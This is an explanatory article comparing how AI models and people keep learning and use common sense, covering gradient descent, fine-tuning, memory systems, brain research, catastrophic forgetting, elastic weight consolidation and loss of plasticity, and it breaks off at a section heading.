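# Continual learning and common sense in AI systems compared with people, and how soon the gaps may close

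## What are continual learning and common sense, and what does a released AI model lack?

Continual learning is the ability to become more competent through successive experiences while keeping earlier abilities. Common sense is everyday knowledge of objects, people and situations, and the ability to apply it unprompted. Nearly every adult has both. A new employee learns a firm's habits over some months without forgetting how to drive, and nobody has to tell her that she can't buy lunch from a locked shop. A developer trains a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and then releases it. After release, the numbers that store what the model has learned normally stay fixed.

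Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, gives an example of the consequence in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025). He sometimes writes an essay with a chatbot, passage by passage. The chatbot's first few suggestions are bad, but after he rewrites a paragraph himself and shows it his version, the next suggestions are good. When the session ends, the chatbot loses what it learned about his style. The reason is where a language model can store information.

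### How training changes the weights

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called its weight, such as −0.180 or 0.191 (examples from Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*). Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), the layers transform it in turn, and the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next.

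Training adjusts the weights by a procedure called gradient descent. Take a toy network with a single weight, −0.180, that must choose between "use" and "utilise" to complete a sentence. A standard formula turns the weight into a probability for "use": 1/(1 + e^0.180), or about 45.5%. Suppose the training text in fact has "use". The loss, a measure of the error, is the negative logarithm of that probability, here 0.787; it would be zero if the network had been certain of the right word. The gradient is the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss rises as the weight rises. Here it is −0.545, so a higher weight would mean a smaller error. One step of gradient descent is then:

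new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight moves from −0.180 to about −0.126. The probability of "use" rises to 46.9% and the loss falls to 0.758. Training a real model adjusts billions of weights at once in this way, and repeats the step over enormous amounts of text. Because many unrelated tasks depend on the same weights, a step that improves one task can damage another. This is the root cause of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network abruptly loses earlier abilities when it trains on something new.

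Developers apply the procedure in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in books, websites and other data. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the loss as the one above averaged over every token in the text, with each prediction depending on all the tokens before it. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The resulting model is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions, so if a user asks it to tidy a paragraph, it may write the next one instead.

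Post-training turns the pretrained model into something like an editor. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on pairs of instructions and good responses, such as a clumsy paragraph and a clean version of it, using the same kind of loss. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and training makes those that earn a high reward more probable. The reward can come from people's preferences or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check. No automatic check exists for prose style, so a chatbot's default manner of editing depends a good deal on the taste of the people who wrote the examples and rated the answers, and Patel was not among them.

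Fine-tuning can also happen after release. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the computation needed by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small added set. If one block of the network is a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA might add two thin grids of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. Multiplied together, they produce a full-size correction, but they hold only 65,536 numbers. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explanatory article, compares the result to a sticky note on a cookbook, which is useful for small changes but can't turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

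In distillation, one model, the student, learns to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. If the teacher gives "use" 90%, "employ" 7% and "utilise" 3%, the student learns from all three figures, whereas ordinary training would give it one right answer. The teacher can be the same model with extra material in its prompt. In principle, a developer could give Patel's corrections to one copy of a chatbot, then train another copy that hasn't read them to match the first copy's probabilities.

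### What a correction changes, and what it leaves alone

An ordinary chat leaves the model's weights unchanged and changes only what is in its context window, the text and other input that the model can take into account at one time. The model's output depends on both its weights and its context, and the user's rewritten paragraph goes into the context. After the user has struck out "utilise" in three paragraphs, the model may be far more likely to write "use" than before, even though its weights are the same. This is called in-context learning. OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated it in 2020, and several companies now offer windows of one to two million tokens, Transformer reports. A new session starts with an empty window, so the model returns to its earlier word choices.

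Saved notes partly get around this. Many chatbots have a memory system, software that stores notes (such as "prefers plain words and short sentences") or past records and puts them back into the context later. Retrieval works similarly on a larger store. Software searches a collection of documents or the web and copies the relevant passages into the context. In both cases, the model reads the information again each time, and its weights don't change.

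Such a note keeps only what somebody, or the model, managed to put into words. Patel doubts that this is enough, and compares it to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and handing written instructions to the next. He also reports that Claude Code, a programming agent, would undo a hard-won improvement after summarizing its session, because the summary had left out the reason for the improvement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that the editing problem is easy to fix. If a few paragraphs of Patel's style are enough to correct the chatbot mid-session, Patel can save a set of them and supply them at the start.

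Mowshowitz seems to be right about style. Samples that worked once should work again, since the model and the input are the same. Providing samples helps less with things that no sample shows, such as why the user cut a good joke or which kinds of opening her readers tend to abandon.

The weights stay the same because no training step runs while people chat, and developers have several reasons to leave it that way. One set of weights usually serves many users, so a lesson from one of them would reach all the others, including users it doesn't suit. Malicious users could teach the model to be abusive. Gabe Goodhart, an engineer at IBM, says in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that static weights build trust, because what worked yesterday should work today. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes the same weights as the rest of its training, and the Oxford Martin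 AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* warns that continual updates might gradually overwrite that safety training. It adds that nobody knows how to reliably remove a bad pattern from the weights, whereas an operator can delete a bad document from a retrieval store.

Some models keep learning after release, which shows that freezing a model's weights is a choice about deployment. The makers of the coding tool Cursor retrain their model Composer on its users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how they collect billions of tokens of interactions, turn them into rewards, compute new weights, test the result for regressions and release it, all in about five hours. In a comparison with users, the model's edits survived in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies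 fell by 3.13%. This seems to conflict with the statement in *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* that nobody yet ships true online weight updates from user data at scale, depending on what counts as "true". Composer learns between versions from the pooled reactions of all its users, so one person's taste has very little effect on it.

Fan, He and colleagues (2026) report a stranger exception in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They let an open model with 27 billion weights edit those weights without using gradient descent. Its edit raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 mathematics problems it had not seen. Smaller models in the same family either made no edit or made edits that broke them.

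### Three things called continual learning

For most of the field's history, continual learning researchers assumed that a model learns before release, through gradient descent on collected data, and stores what it learns in its weights. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, point out that the goal of continual learning requires none of this. Systems now also accumulate abilities in notes, stored skills and rules outside the weights. As these assumptions have loosened, people have come to use "continual learning" for at least three different problems.

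The oldest is keeping old skills while adding new ones. In the formal version, a model learns a series of tasks in order, each with its own data, and must finish with a low total loss over all of them, although it can no longer freely consult the data from earlier tasks. A chatbot that learned Patel's style by updating its weights, but then edited contracts worse than before, would have failed. Researchers measure this as backward transfer, the average change in accuracy on the earlier tasks from just after the model learned each one to the end of the series. A negative number means forgetting.

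Keeping facts current, by contrast, requires replacing some old knowledge. If the user's magazine switches from British to American spelling, the chatbot has to replace that rule and leave its other knowledge of the magazine unchanged. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), from a group at UC Berkeley and elsewhere, includes a test of this kind, built from four snapshots of Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. It checks whether a model learns the facts that changed and still gets the unchanged ones right. The paper uses the term "catastrophic memorizing" for retaining the outdated version of a fact.

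Continual learning also includes improving at a job through practice, which is what Patel misses most. His human editors became very good without being given a dataset, by noticing small things for themselves, thinking about what the audience liked and adjusting how they worked. Learning this way depends heavily on sample efficiency, how much a learner improves per example or attempt, since an editor gets perhaps a few hundred pieces a year to learn from. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) counts it as continual learning whether an agent, a model that acts through software tools, uses its experience to update its weights, the lasting records around it, or both.

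A method can do well on one of these problems and badly on another, so a claim that continual learning is solved or hopeless is unclear unless we know which problem it refers to. The Berkeley group tested eight methods on the same small model (8 billion weights). Methods that use distillation accumulated skills steadily but were poor at replacing outdated facts. A form of online reinforcement learning handled changed facts best, but did worse when rewards were noisy. One method that only rewrites the model's instructions gained almost 40% on questions about company finances, then lost nearly all of that gain after the next stage, which covered biology. The ranking could well differ for the largest models.

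### Two parts of common sense

Common sense also has two parts. One is knowing everyday facts, such as that cars do not move by themselves and that guests need an address. The other is noticing, without a hint, when such a fact matters. If an editor who must cut a party invitation by a third removes the address, he has followed the instruction. He surely knows that guests need an address, but he didn't think of it while cutting.

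A question that spread online in early 2026 tests whether a model notices an unstated fact. If someone wants to wash their car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should they walk or drive? *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that a Mastodon user asked four chatbots, and all four recommended walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) shows one reply that praises the question as trickier than it sounds, still recommends walking, and gives difficulty walking as the only reason to drive.

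Measurements in *The Model Says Walk* (2026) suggest that these models do know what a car wash is for. Six of seven open models preferred walking in all six phrasings of the question, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B always preferred driving. Yet at any given distance, all seven leaned less towards walking to the car wash than towards walking to a coffee shop, so the purpose of the trip did influence them. The short distance influenced them more, and when the researchers masked it, every model moved towards driving. The paper dates from March 2026, so it covers none of the newest models.

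People discuss continual learning and common sense together because both concern what a person gains from ordinary experience and a model has to get from text, designed training or notes. Both also involve the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. This is the problem of working out which unstated facts about the world are affected when something changes. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* presents a test that covers both abilities. Among other things, it checks whether a system brings up newly learned facts when they are only implicitly relevant. For example, suppose a user tells a chatbot in March that her magazine has given up its print edition, and in April asks it to tidy a paragraph that ends "see page 12". A good human editor would remember the news and realize that the page number has to go.

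## How do people keep learning, and how much experience do they need?

An editor who hears once that a magazine has ended its print edition can still use that fact a month later, and her grammar is no worse for having learned it. This combination is hard for a neural network because the same weights store both its facts and its grammar. Large training steps can store the fact after one example but may damage the grammar, while small steps require many repetitions of the fact. The best-known explanation of how people manage both is complementary learning systems theory. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) proposed that the brain has a fast learning system and a slow one, and that the fast system teaches the slow one.

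### A fast learner and a slow one

The fast learner is the hippocampus, a small curved structure deep in each half of the brain. When the editor hears the news once, connections between cells there change enough to store the episode. She has had many similar conversations with this publisher, and the hippocampus limits how much they blur together by using mostly different cells for each one. *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* (Singh and Schapiro, 2026) reports that only 1–2% of cells fire at a time in the region that does much of this separating. Later, a fragment such as the words "see page 12" can bring back the rest of the memory.

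The slow learner is the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It stores knowledge in overlapping patterns, so what the editor learned from fifty magazines also applies to the fifty-first. But because the patterns overlap, changing one memory disturbs others, as it does in an artificial network. According to the theory, the neocortex therefore learns in small steps and needs new material to be mixed in with other things.

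Replay does the mixing. During rest and sleep, the hippocampus reactivates recent episodes, and the neocortex learns a little from each, in between others. After enough repetitions, the neocortex holds the knowledge itself. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need*, add that replay can favour the experiences that matter most for the learner's goals. A rare but costly mistake could then teach the editor more than a hundred routine mornings. (Machine-learning researchers use replay too, by mixing old examples into new training.)

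Much of the evidence comes from people with brain damage. Patients who lose the hippocampus have trouble forming new memories and recalling recent ones, but their old memories tend to survive. The theory predicts this, because the old memories should have reached the neocortex before the damage. Researchers have also observed replay directly, first in sleeping rats, as *A model of bi-directional interactions between complementary learning systems* recounts. Hippocampal cells that fire when a rat is in particular places fire again during rest and sleep, with the activity sped up. Replay is well established, but its role in teaching the neocortex is harder to demonstrate.

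Learning does not divide entirely cleanly into fast memory for episodes and slow general knowledge. People can pick up regularities within minutes, such as which shapes tend to follow one another on a screen, and the neocortex is supposed to be too slow for that. Singh and Schapiro think the hippocampus does this too, through a second pathway that learns more gradually and lets memories overlap. In two of the studies they review, patients with amnesia scored at or near chance on such regularities. But they were tested after the training, so they may have learned the patterns and then forgotten them. *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* describes two other complications. Some memories may depend on the hippocampus for life, and the neocortex can absorb new knowledge quickly if it fits what a person already knows.

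The theory also suggests a comparison with language models. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) likens the neocortex to a model's weights and the hippocampus to its context window, since the hippocampus and the context window both hold recent experience. If the comparison holds, an ordinary chatbot has both learning systems but no equivalent of sleep, when the contents of the context window could be used to update the weights.

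### What happens when people learn one task after another

Schools teach French and Spanish in separate lessons, as the review *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* points out, although we might expect people to learn best from mixed lessons if the brain needs to mix its experiences. *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines* (Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether separate or mixed training works better for people and for networks.

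About 200 adults played an online gardening game. They saw pictures of trees and had to learn by trial and error which ones would grow in a north garden and which in a south garden. In one garden the answer depended on how leafy the tree was, and in the other on how many branches it had, but the players weren't told this. Everyone had 200 practice trials per garden. One group finished all 200 for one garden before starting the other, while another group had the trials for both gardens mixed in random order. The final test used new trees, switched between gardens at random and gave no feedback.

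The group that had learned in blocks did better on this test by 0.47 standard deviations, even though it had switched gardens only once in training and the test should have favoured the group with mixed practice. That is a moderate effect, so many people in the mixed group still did better than people in the blocked group.

The researchers then trained image-recognition networks on the same game, with 10,000 trials per garden, fifty times as many as the people had. With mixed training, the networks became almost perfect at both gardens. With blocked training, they mastered the first garden, then fell to chance on it after learning the second.

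Flesch and colleagues suspect that people did well because they already saw trees in a useful way. In a further experiment, they asked players to arrange the trees by similarity before playing, and those who sorted them neatly by leaves and branches gained most from learning in blocks. To give a network similar prior knowledge, they first trained it to compress and reconstruct pictures of trees, which reduced its forgetting but did not eliminate it. Flesch and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with people is uneven, because the adults had a lifetime of visual experience while the original networks started from random weights.

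Training in blocks doesn't always help. When the researchers changed the game so that each answer depended on leaves and branches together, the blocked group was no more accurate than the mixed one. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* cites an experiment in which people did better with mixed training, by 0.33 standard deviations, when the categories had no short rule. So people may have resisted forgetting in the first game in large part because they found two simple rules and kept them apart.

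People also don't always keep their rules separate. In an experiment from *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* (Holton, Braun and colleagues, 2025), players learned where six plants lived on a ring-shaped map in summer and in winter. The winter position was always a fixed angle from the summer one, say 120° clockwise. Players then learned six new plants, for which the angle was the same, 30° different or 180° different, and then returned to the first six.

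A small change of rule interfered with the old rule more than a large one did. Of the players whose angle had shifted by 30°, 47.5% applied the new rule to the old plants. Small networks trained on the same sequences also overwrote the old rule when the new one was similar, because they reused the same internal patterns for both. This reuse made learning faster. When the new rule was very different, the networks formed separate patterns for it and kept the old rule.

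The players who overwrote the old rule were also better at applying the first rule to a plant whose winter position they hadn't seen (81% accuracy against 69%), and they adapted faster to the second set. But they were worse at remembering individual summer positions. Seeing what two tasks have in common seems to come with some forgetting, for people as well as networks. An editor who moves from one British magazine to another with a slightly different house style could well have the same problem when she goes back.

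*Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* (Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield, 2026) compared transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with 530 people across several experiments. In each trial, a player saw a ring of pictures and numbers and had to give the number that went with one of the pictures. The correct number was always three steps clockwise from that picture. Players could either discover this rule and read the answer off the ring, which resembles in-context learning, or memorise a number for each picture, which resembles learning in the weights.

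Which of these happened depended largely on the mix of examples. After practice in which all pictures were equally common, people scored 85.7% on new pictures but did no better than chance when they had to rely on memory. After practice dominated by a few pictures, they scored 17.0% on new pictures and 97.4% from memory. Small transformers showed nearly the same pattern. When training contained both kinds of example in random order, 34% of people and 62% of transformers learned both strategies.

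The order of training affected people and transformers differently. People who saw varied examples first did better with the rule than those who saw repetitive ones first, and they memorised just as well. Transformers lost whichever strategy they had learned first when the examples changed. These transformers had only two layers and began with no knowledge, so the result may not apply to a large pretrained model. The human results suggest that people who learn the rule early keep it when they later memorise examples, but that memorising first can make the rule harder to find.

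### Words heard and words read

Estimates of the speech that children hear run from about 2 million to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of twelve. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word, so:

15 trillion tokens × 0.75 = 11.25 trillion words

11.25 trillion ÷ 84 million ≈ 134,000

Llama 3 was therefore trained on at least 134,000 times as many words as a twelve-year-old has heard, or about 470,000 times as many using the lower estimate of what children hear. A child at the high end of the range would need 1.6 million years to hear that many words.

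The ratio exaggerates how badly models learn language, because it compares different kinds of learning. A child also learns by seeing, touching and moving things, which a word count leaves out. The model's text also covers law, chemistry and several programming languages, which twelve-year-olds don't learn from conversation.

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, removes part of this mismatch. Entrants train language models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category, with much of the text taken from speech and from writing for children. After the first round, the organisers reported that the winning models outperformed models trained on trillions of words. The tests mostly covered grammar and understanding short texts, so the result is little evidence of how much text a model needs for tasks such as drafting a contract.

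In the second round, in 2024, the best of 31 entries was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. No entry that learned from pictures as well as text beat the organisers' baseline, although children benefit from seeing what people are talking about. Scores also rose with the amount of computation, which teams could increase by training on the same words repeatedly. For 2025, the organisers limited entrants to ten passes over the data, which is still more repetition than most children get. Even so, the challenge suggests that language models need only a small part of their trillions of training words to learn grammar, and most of the rest to learn knowledge and skills.

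### Twenty hours behind the wheel

On 22 November 2026, after Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Elon Musk said that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that there was still no level-5 autonomous driving, in which a car can drive itself anywhere a person could. He wrote that most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, while Musk has billions of hours of training data. NDTV (2026) reported the post and some of the objections to it.

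One user pointed out that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. At 15 waking hours a day, that is about 93,000 hours, in which she has learned how objects move, what a child near a ball is likely to do and how it feels to ride in a car. This is a good objection to the 20-hour figure, but most of LeCun's gap remains, since even one billion hours is more than 10,000 times as many as 93,000. Many of the recorded hours probably show uneventful driving, from which neither a person nor a machine would learn much, so the difference in useful experience may be much smaller.

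Evolution gave the teenager a start as well. LeCun accepts the general point, having argued with two co-authors eight months earlier that no animal begins life with a randomly connected brain. Their examples of inborn signals include a reaction to objects that loom towards the viewer, which is useful when driving. But the human genome has about 3 billion letters, which fit into roughly 750 megabytes, while the weights of the largest Llama 3 model take up about 810 gigabytes in their usual format. Evolution therefore can't have passed on anything like a pretrained model's store of facts. It can pass on a good arrangement of the brain and good rules for learning, and these might explain much of the difference in learning speed.

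Another user correctly objected that driverless cars already take customers. Waymo has offered driverless rides to the public since 2020. Its cars operate only in chosen service areas, so they don't meet the level-5 standard, but they are strong evidence that machines can drive. They don't show how efficiently machines learn to drive, which is the stronger part of LeCun's complaint.

The gap looks larger or smaller depending on how much earlier experience is counted. If pretraining corresponds to evolution and childhood together, 20 driving lessons should be compared with what a pretrained model needs to learn one more skill. *Comparing supervised learning dynamics* (2024) found that image-recognition networks could match people's data efficiency, but the networks first learned things specific to the training examples and only later generalised to new ones, whereas people generalised almost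 from the beginning.

### Watching, doing and deciding which to do

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) propose a way to close the gap in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, the paper on animals and machines mentioned above. They argue that people learn faster partly because they choose how to learn. A toddler with a new toy may shake it, watch another child play with it or stop and think. Engineers make such choices for AI systems in advance.

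The proposal has three parts. System A learns by observation, building a model that predicts what comes next. Babies learn this way before they can do much else. At six months they can tell individual monkey faces apart, and by nine months they have specialised in human faces. System B learns from the results of its actions, as toddlers do when they learn to walk. A good predictive model from System A saves System B many failed attempts, and System B's actions give System A better things to observe.

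System M is the controller. It monitors signals such as surprise and uncertainty and uses them to connect the other parts in different ways, but doesn't process sights or movements itself. If a robot's predictions about a new kind of door keep failing, System M might make it stop pushing and watch someone open one. At night it could shut off the senses and have both learners practise on stored memories, much as complementary learning systems theory describes. A simulated form of evolution would find System M's own rules beforehand, and they would stay fixed for the robot's lifetime.

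The paper calls this design a blueprint and reports no experiments on it. The evidence for it comes from research on infants and animals, and from AI systems that contain some of its parts. MuZero, for example, learned to predict how games such as Go unfold and used those predictions to plan moves at a superhuman level. Other systems choose which memories to replay by how surprising they were. The parts have worked in games and simulations, which makes the design plausible, but nobody has shown that one controller can run them all in an ordinary kitchen.

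Dupoux and colleagues think that fully autonomous learners with a broad range are probably decades away, and the simulated evolution is one of the difficulties. Each simulated lifetime provides only one data point, and the search needs millions. If each lifetime included 84 million words of speech, a million lifetimes would come to 84 trillion words, more than seven times as many as Llama 3 was trained on. The simulation would also have to supply what the learner sees.

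## Why does a neural network forget when it learns something new?

In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network to add 1 to single digits. It learned all 17 sums, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9. They then trained it on 17 sums with a 2 in them and kept testing it on the old ones. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that the share of old sums the network got right fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth.

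People forget too, but more slowly. In a 1959 experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (such as "dax" with "regal"), then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the old pairs gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, it forgot the old pairs abruptly. Researchers already knew that new learning disturbs old learning in such networks, but had assumed the effect was mild.

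A test score of zero can exaggerate how much a network has forgotten. The early tests counted an answer as forgotten if any part of the network's output was more than 0.5 away from the correct value, so a network could fail the test while retaining much of what it had learned. When other researchers retrained networks that seemed to have forgotten everything, the networks often relearned the old material very quickly. Later work found cases where they didn't, so some of the forgetting is real whether it is measured by test score or by relearning speed.

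### Two tasks and two weights

A model with only two weights is enough to show how this happens. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and its prediction is:

w1x1 + w2x2

Both weights start at 0. In task A the input is (1, 1) and the right answer is 2. In task B the input is (1, 0) and the right answer is 0. If the loss is half the squared error, gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the error times that weight's input, so a weight whose input is 0 doesn't change.

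In task A both inputs are 1, so the two weights rise together until they reach (1, 1) and the prediction is 2. For task B the model then predicts 1, which is too high, so training on B lowers w1 to 0. w2 stays at 1 because its input is 0 in this task. The weights end at (0, 1), and the prediction for task A has fallen from 2 to 1.

The model didn't have to lose anything, because the weights (0, 2) solve both tasks. Any two weights that add up to 2 solve task A, and any pair with w1 = 0 solves task B. But B's loss contains nothing about A, so gradient descent takes the shortest route to w1 = 0 and stops there. If training alternates between the tasks, each one corrects the damage from the other:

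| Training so far | Weights (w1, w2) | Prediction for A (target 2) | Prediction for B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| A | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| A, B | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| A, B, A | (0.5, 1.5) | 2 | 0.5 |
| A, B, A, B | (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 0 |
| Many more rounds | close to (0, 2) | close to 2 | close to 0 |

The error on task A halves with every further round. After ten of them it is about 0.001.

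The tasks interfere because they both use x1. Suppose task B had the input (1, −1) instead. Training on it would raise one weight by exactly as much as it lowered the other, so their sum would stay at 2 and the network would still get task A right. French argued that overlap between patterns of activity inside a network causes most catastrophic forgetting. He reduced the overlap by strengthening the most active units for each example and weakening the rest, so that fewer units took part. This helped as long as there weren't too many examples to learn.

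Less overlap also makes a network worse at generalising to new examples. The two-weight model predicted 1 for task B before any training on it, because training on task A had changed w1. That prediction was wrong, but it could have been right if the tasks had had more in common.

The small model's prediction for A worsens steadily as w1 falls, but larger networks can forget more suddenly. French describes "weight cliffs" in these networks, places where even a small change to the weights badly disrupts what the network learned before.

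### Replay, protected weights and added capacity

Replay mixes examples of task A into the training for task B, as in the alternating rows of the table. Some rats may also need this kind of mixing. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. They learned the 40-second wait no faster the second time. Rats that had practised both waits together could switch between them quickly.

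Simple versions of replay are hard to beat. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* mentions GDumb, a method that does little more than store examples, yet outperformed many sophisticated methods on standard tests. But the stored examples take up memory and may include people's private data. A second network can generate imitation examples instead, but it also needs to be trained and kept up to date.

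Elastic weight consolidation manages without old examples. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, compare it to a set of springs. Each spring pulls one weight back towards its value at the end of task A, and the springs are stiffer for the weights that matter more to A. During training on task B, the network minimises:

L(w) = L_B(w) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (wᵢ − w*ᵢ)²

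Here L_B is the loss on task B, w*ᵢ is the value of weight i after task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. Fᵢ is the importance of weight i to task A, taken from the diagonal of a table called the Fisher information matrix. Near the end of training on A, Fᵢ equals the second derivative of A's loss, which is how sharply the loss curves upwards when only weight i changes.

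In the two-weight example, both importances are 1. With λ = 1, training on task B therefore minimises:

½w1² + ½(w1 − 1)² + ½(w2 − 1)²

The second weight stays at 1, and the first settles at 0.5, halfway between its old value and the value task B needs. The model then predicts 1.5 for task A and 0.5 for task B, an error of 0.5 on each. Changing λ only moves the error from one task to the other. At λ = 9, for example, task A is off by 0.1 and task B by 0.9.

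No value of λ leads to (0, 2), because the formula has only one importance per weight. For task A, a rise in w2 would make up for a fall in w1, but the penalty resists both changes. A penalty with an importance for every pair of weights would allow this trade and solve the example exactly. A network with a billion weights would then need a billion billion importances, so the method keeps only the diagonal entries, one for each weight.

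The method suits large networks better than it suits this example, because many of their weights matter little to task A and can change freely. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits. For each new task, they chose a new random rearrangement of the pixels and applied it to every image, so the network had to learn to read the digits afresh. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Equally stiff springs on all the weights protected the first task fairly well but kept the network from learning the second properly. When each spring's stiffness matched the importance of its weight, the network learned a long series of tasks and its errors grew only modestly.

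They also trained a network to play sets of ten Atari games in turn. Each game counted for at most 1 point, for play at human level or better, so the maximum total was 10. The total stayed below 1 with ordinary training, but the network learned several games with elastic weight consolidation. It also had help from replaying recent experience from each game, a few weights specific to each game, and a component that identified the current game.

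Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments in a paper with the same title. They confirmed that the method greatly reduces forgetting but makes the network slightly worse at learning the new tasks. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* reports that the method tends to fail on a harder kind of test, in which new categories keep arriving and the network must choose among all of them without being told which task an example comes from.

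Another way to protect old learning is to change the direction of each update. Orthogonal Gradient Descent, one of the methods that Hou and colleagues survey, removes from each new update the part that would alter the network's earlier answers. In the example, training on task B would normally move the weights straight from (1, 1) to (0, 1). With that part removed, w2 must rise by as much as w1 falls, so the weights move to (0, 2) instead. The method has to store the directions that matter to earlier tasks, and in a deep network these directions shift as the weights change, so the protection is only approximate.

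The last of the classical remedies is to add capacity. Suppose the developer freezes the two weights at (1, 1) and adds a third input, which is 1 during task B and 0 otherwise. Training on B then sets the third weight to −1. The model predicts 1 − 1 = 0 for task B and still predicts 2 for task A. (Elastic weight consolidation would find the same solution here, because the new weight has no importance for A and can change without penalty.) Progressive Networks do this on a larger scale by adding a column of units for each task, with connections to the earlier columns. They forget nothing, but they grow with every task. They also need some way to identify the current task, as the third input does in the example.

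### When a network can no longer learn

These remedies all assume that the network can still learn the new task. But a network can also keep its old abilities while slowly losing the ability to learn new ones, a failure researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues ran far more training than usual to find out how general this failure is in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024).

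The main test used ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The network had to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, and then move on to another pair, such as stop signs and school buses. A thousand kinds of object give about half a million pairs. For each pair, the network trained on 1,200 images, going through them 250 times, and was then tested on 200 new ones. Forgetting doesn't affect the score, because each test covers only the latest pair. Since the pairs don't get harder over time, a falling score means the network is getting worse at learning.

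On the early pairs, networks got up to 88% right. By the 2,000th pair, they scored close to or below a linear network, which has no hidden layers and can do little more than add up weighted pixel values. The learning rate and the network's design affected when the decline began, but it occurred in a wide range of cases.

In another test, a network learned to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. It also kept training on the old kinds, so that forgetting would not affect the results. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same images, which means its earlier learning helped. After 40 kinds the advantage began to disappear, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower than the fresh network's. The study also included a simulated ant-like robot learning to walk. Even when the ground never changed, the robot's performance with a standard reinforcement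 learning method improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every time.

Dohare and colleagues examined the networks and found three changes that accompanied the decline. First, many units had died. A common type of unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. If the total is negative for every example, the output and gradient are always zero, so training can't revive the unit. In one experiment with shuffled digits, up to a quarter of the units were dead after 800 tasks. Second, the remaining units had become more alike, so they offered fewer distinct features to build on. Third, the weights had grown larger, which tends to slow gradient descent. None of the three is a full explanation, since a common training technique called dropout worsened plasticity loss without worsening any of them.

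A new network has small, random weights and varied units, and the study's remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps restoring a little of that condition. After each training step, it updates a running measure of how useful every unit is:

new utility = 0.99 × old utility + 0.01 × |output| × sum of |outgoing weights|

A unit has low utility if its output or its outgoing weights are small. Occasionally, the algorithm picks the least useful unit in a layer and gives it new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit doesn't affect the network's answers until training changes them. This also means a new unit starts with zero utility, so the algorithm protects it from being replaced again for a set number of updates. Resets are rare, and in the test with 100 kinds of object, the algorithm reset about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512.

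With this change, the network kept its plasticity through all the photograph tests. Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent alone is not enough and that lasting learning needs a random element, though their own results are somewhat less clear-cut. A much older technique, which pulls all the weights towards zero, let the network keep improving over at least 5,000 pairs of photographs. On the shuffled digits, it helped but didn't stop the decline. So the random resets seem to add something, though how much depends on the problem.

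### Sutton and Javed's case for learning without end

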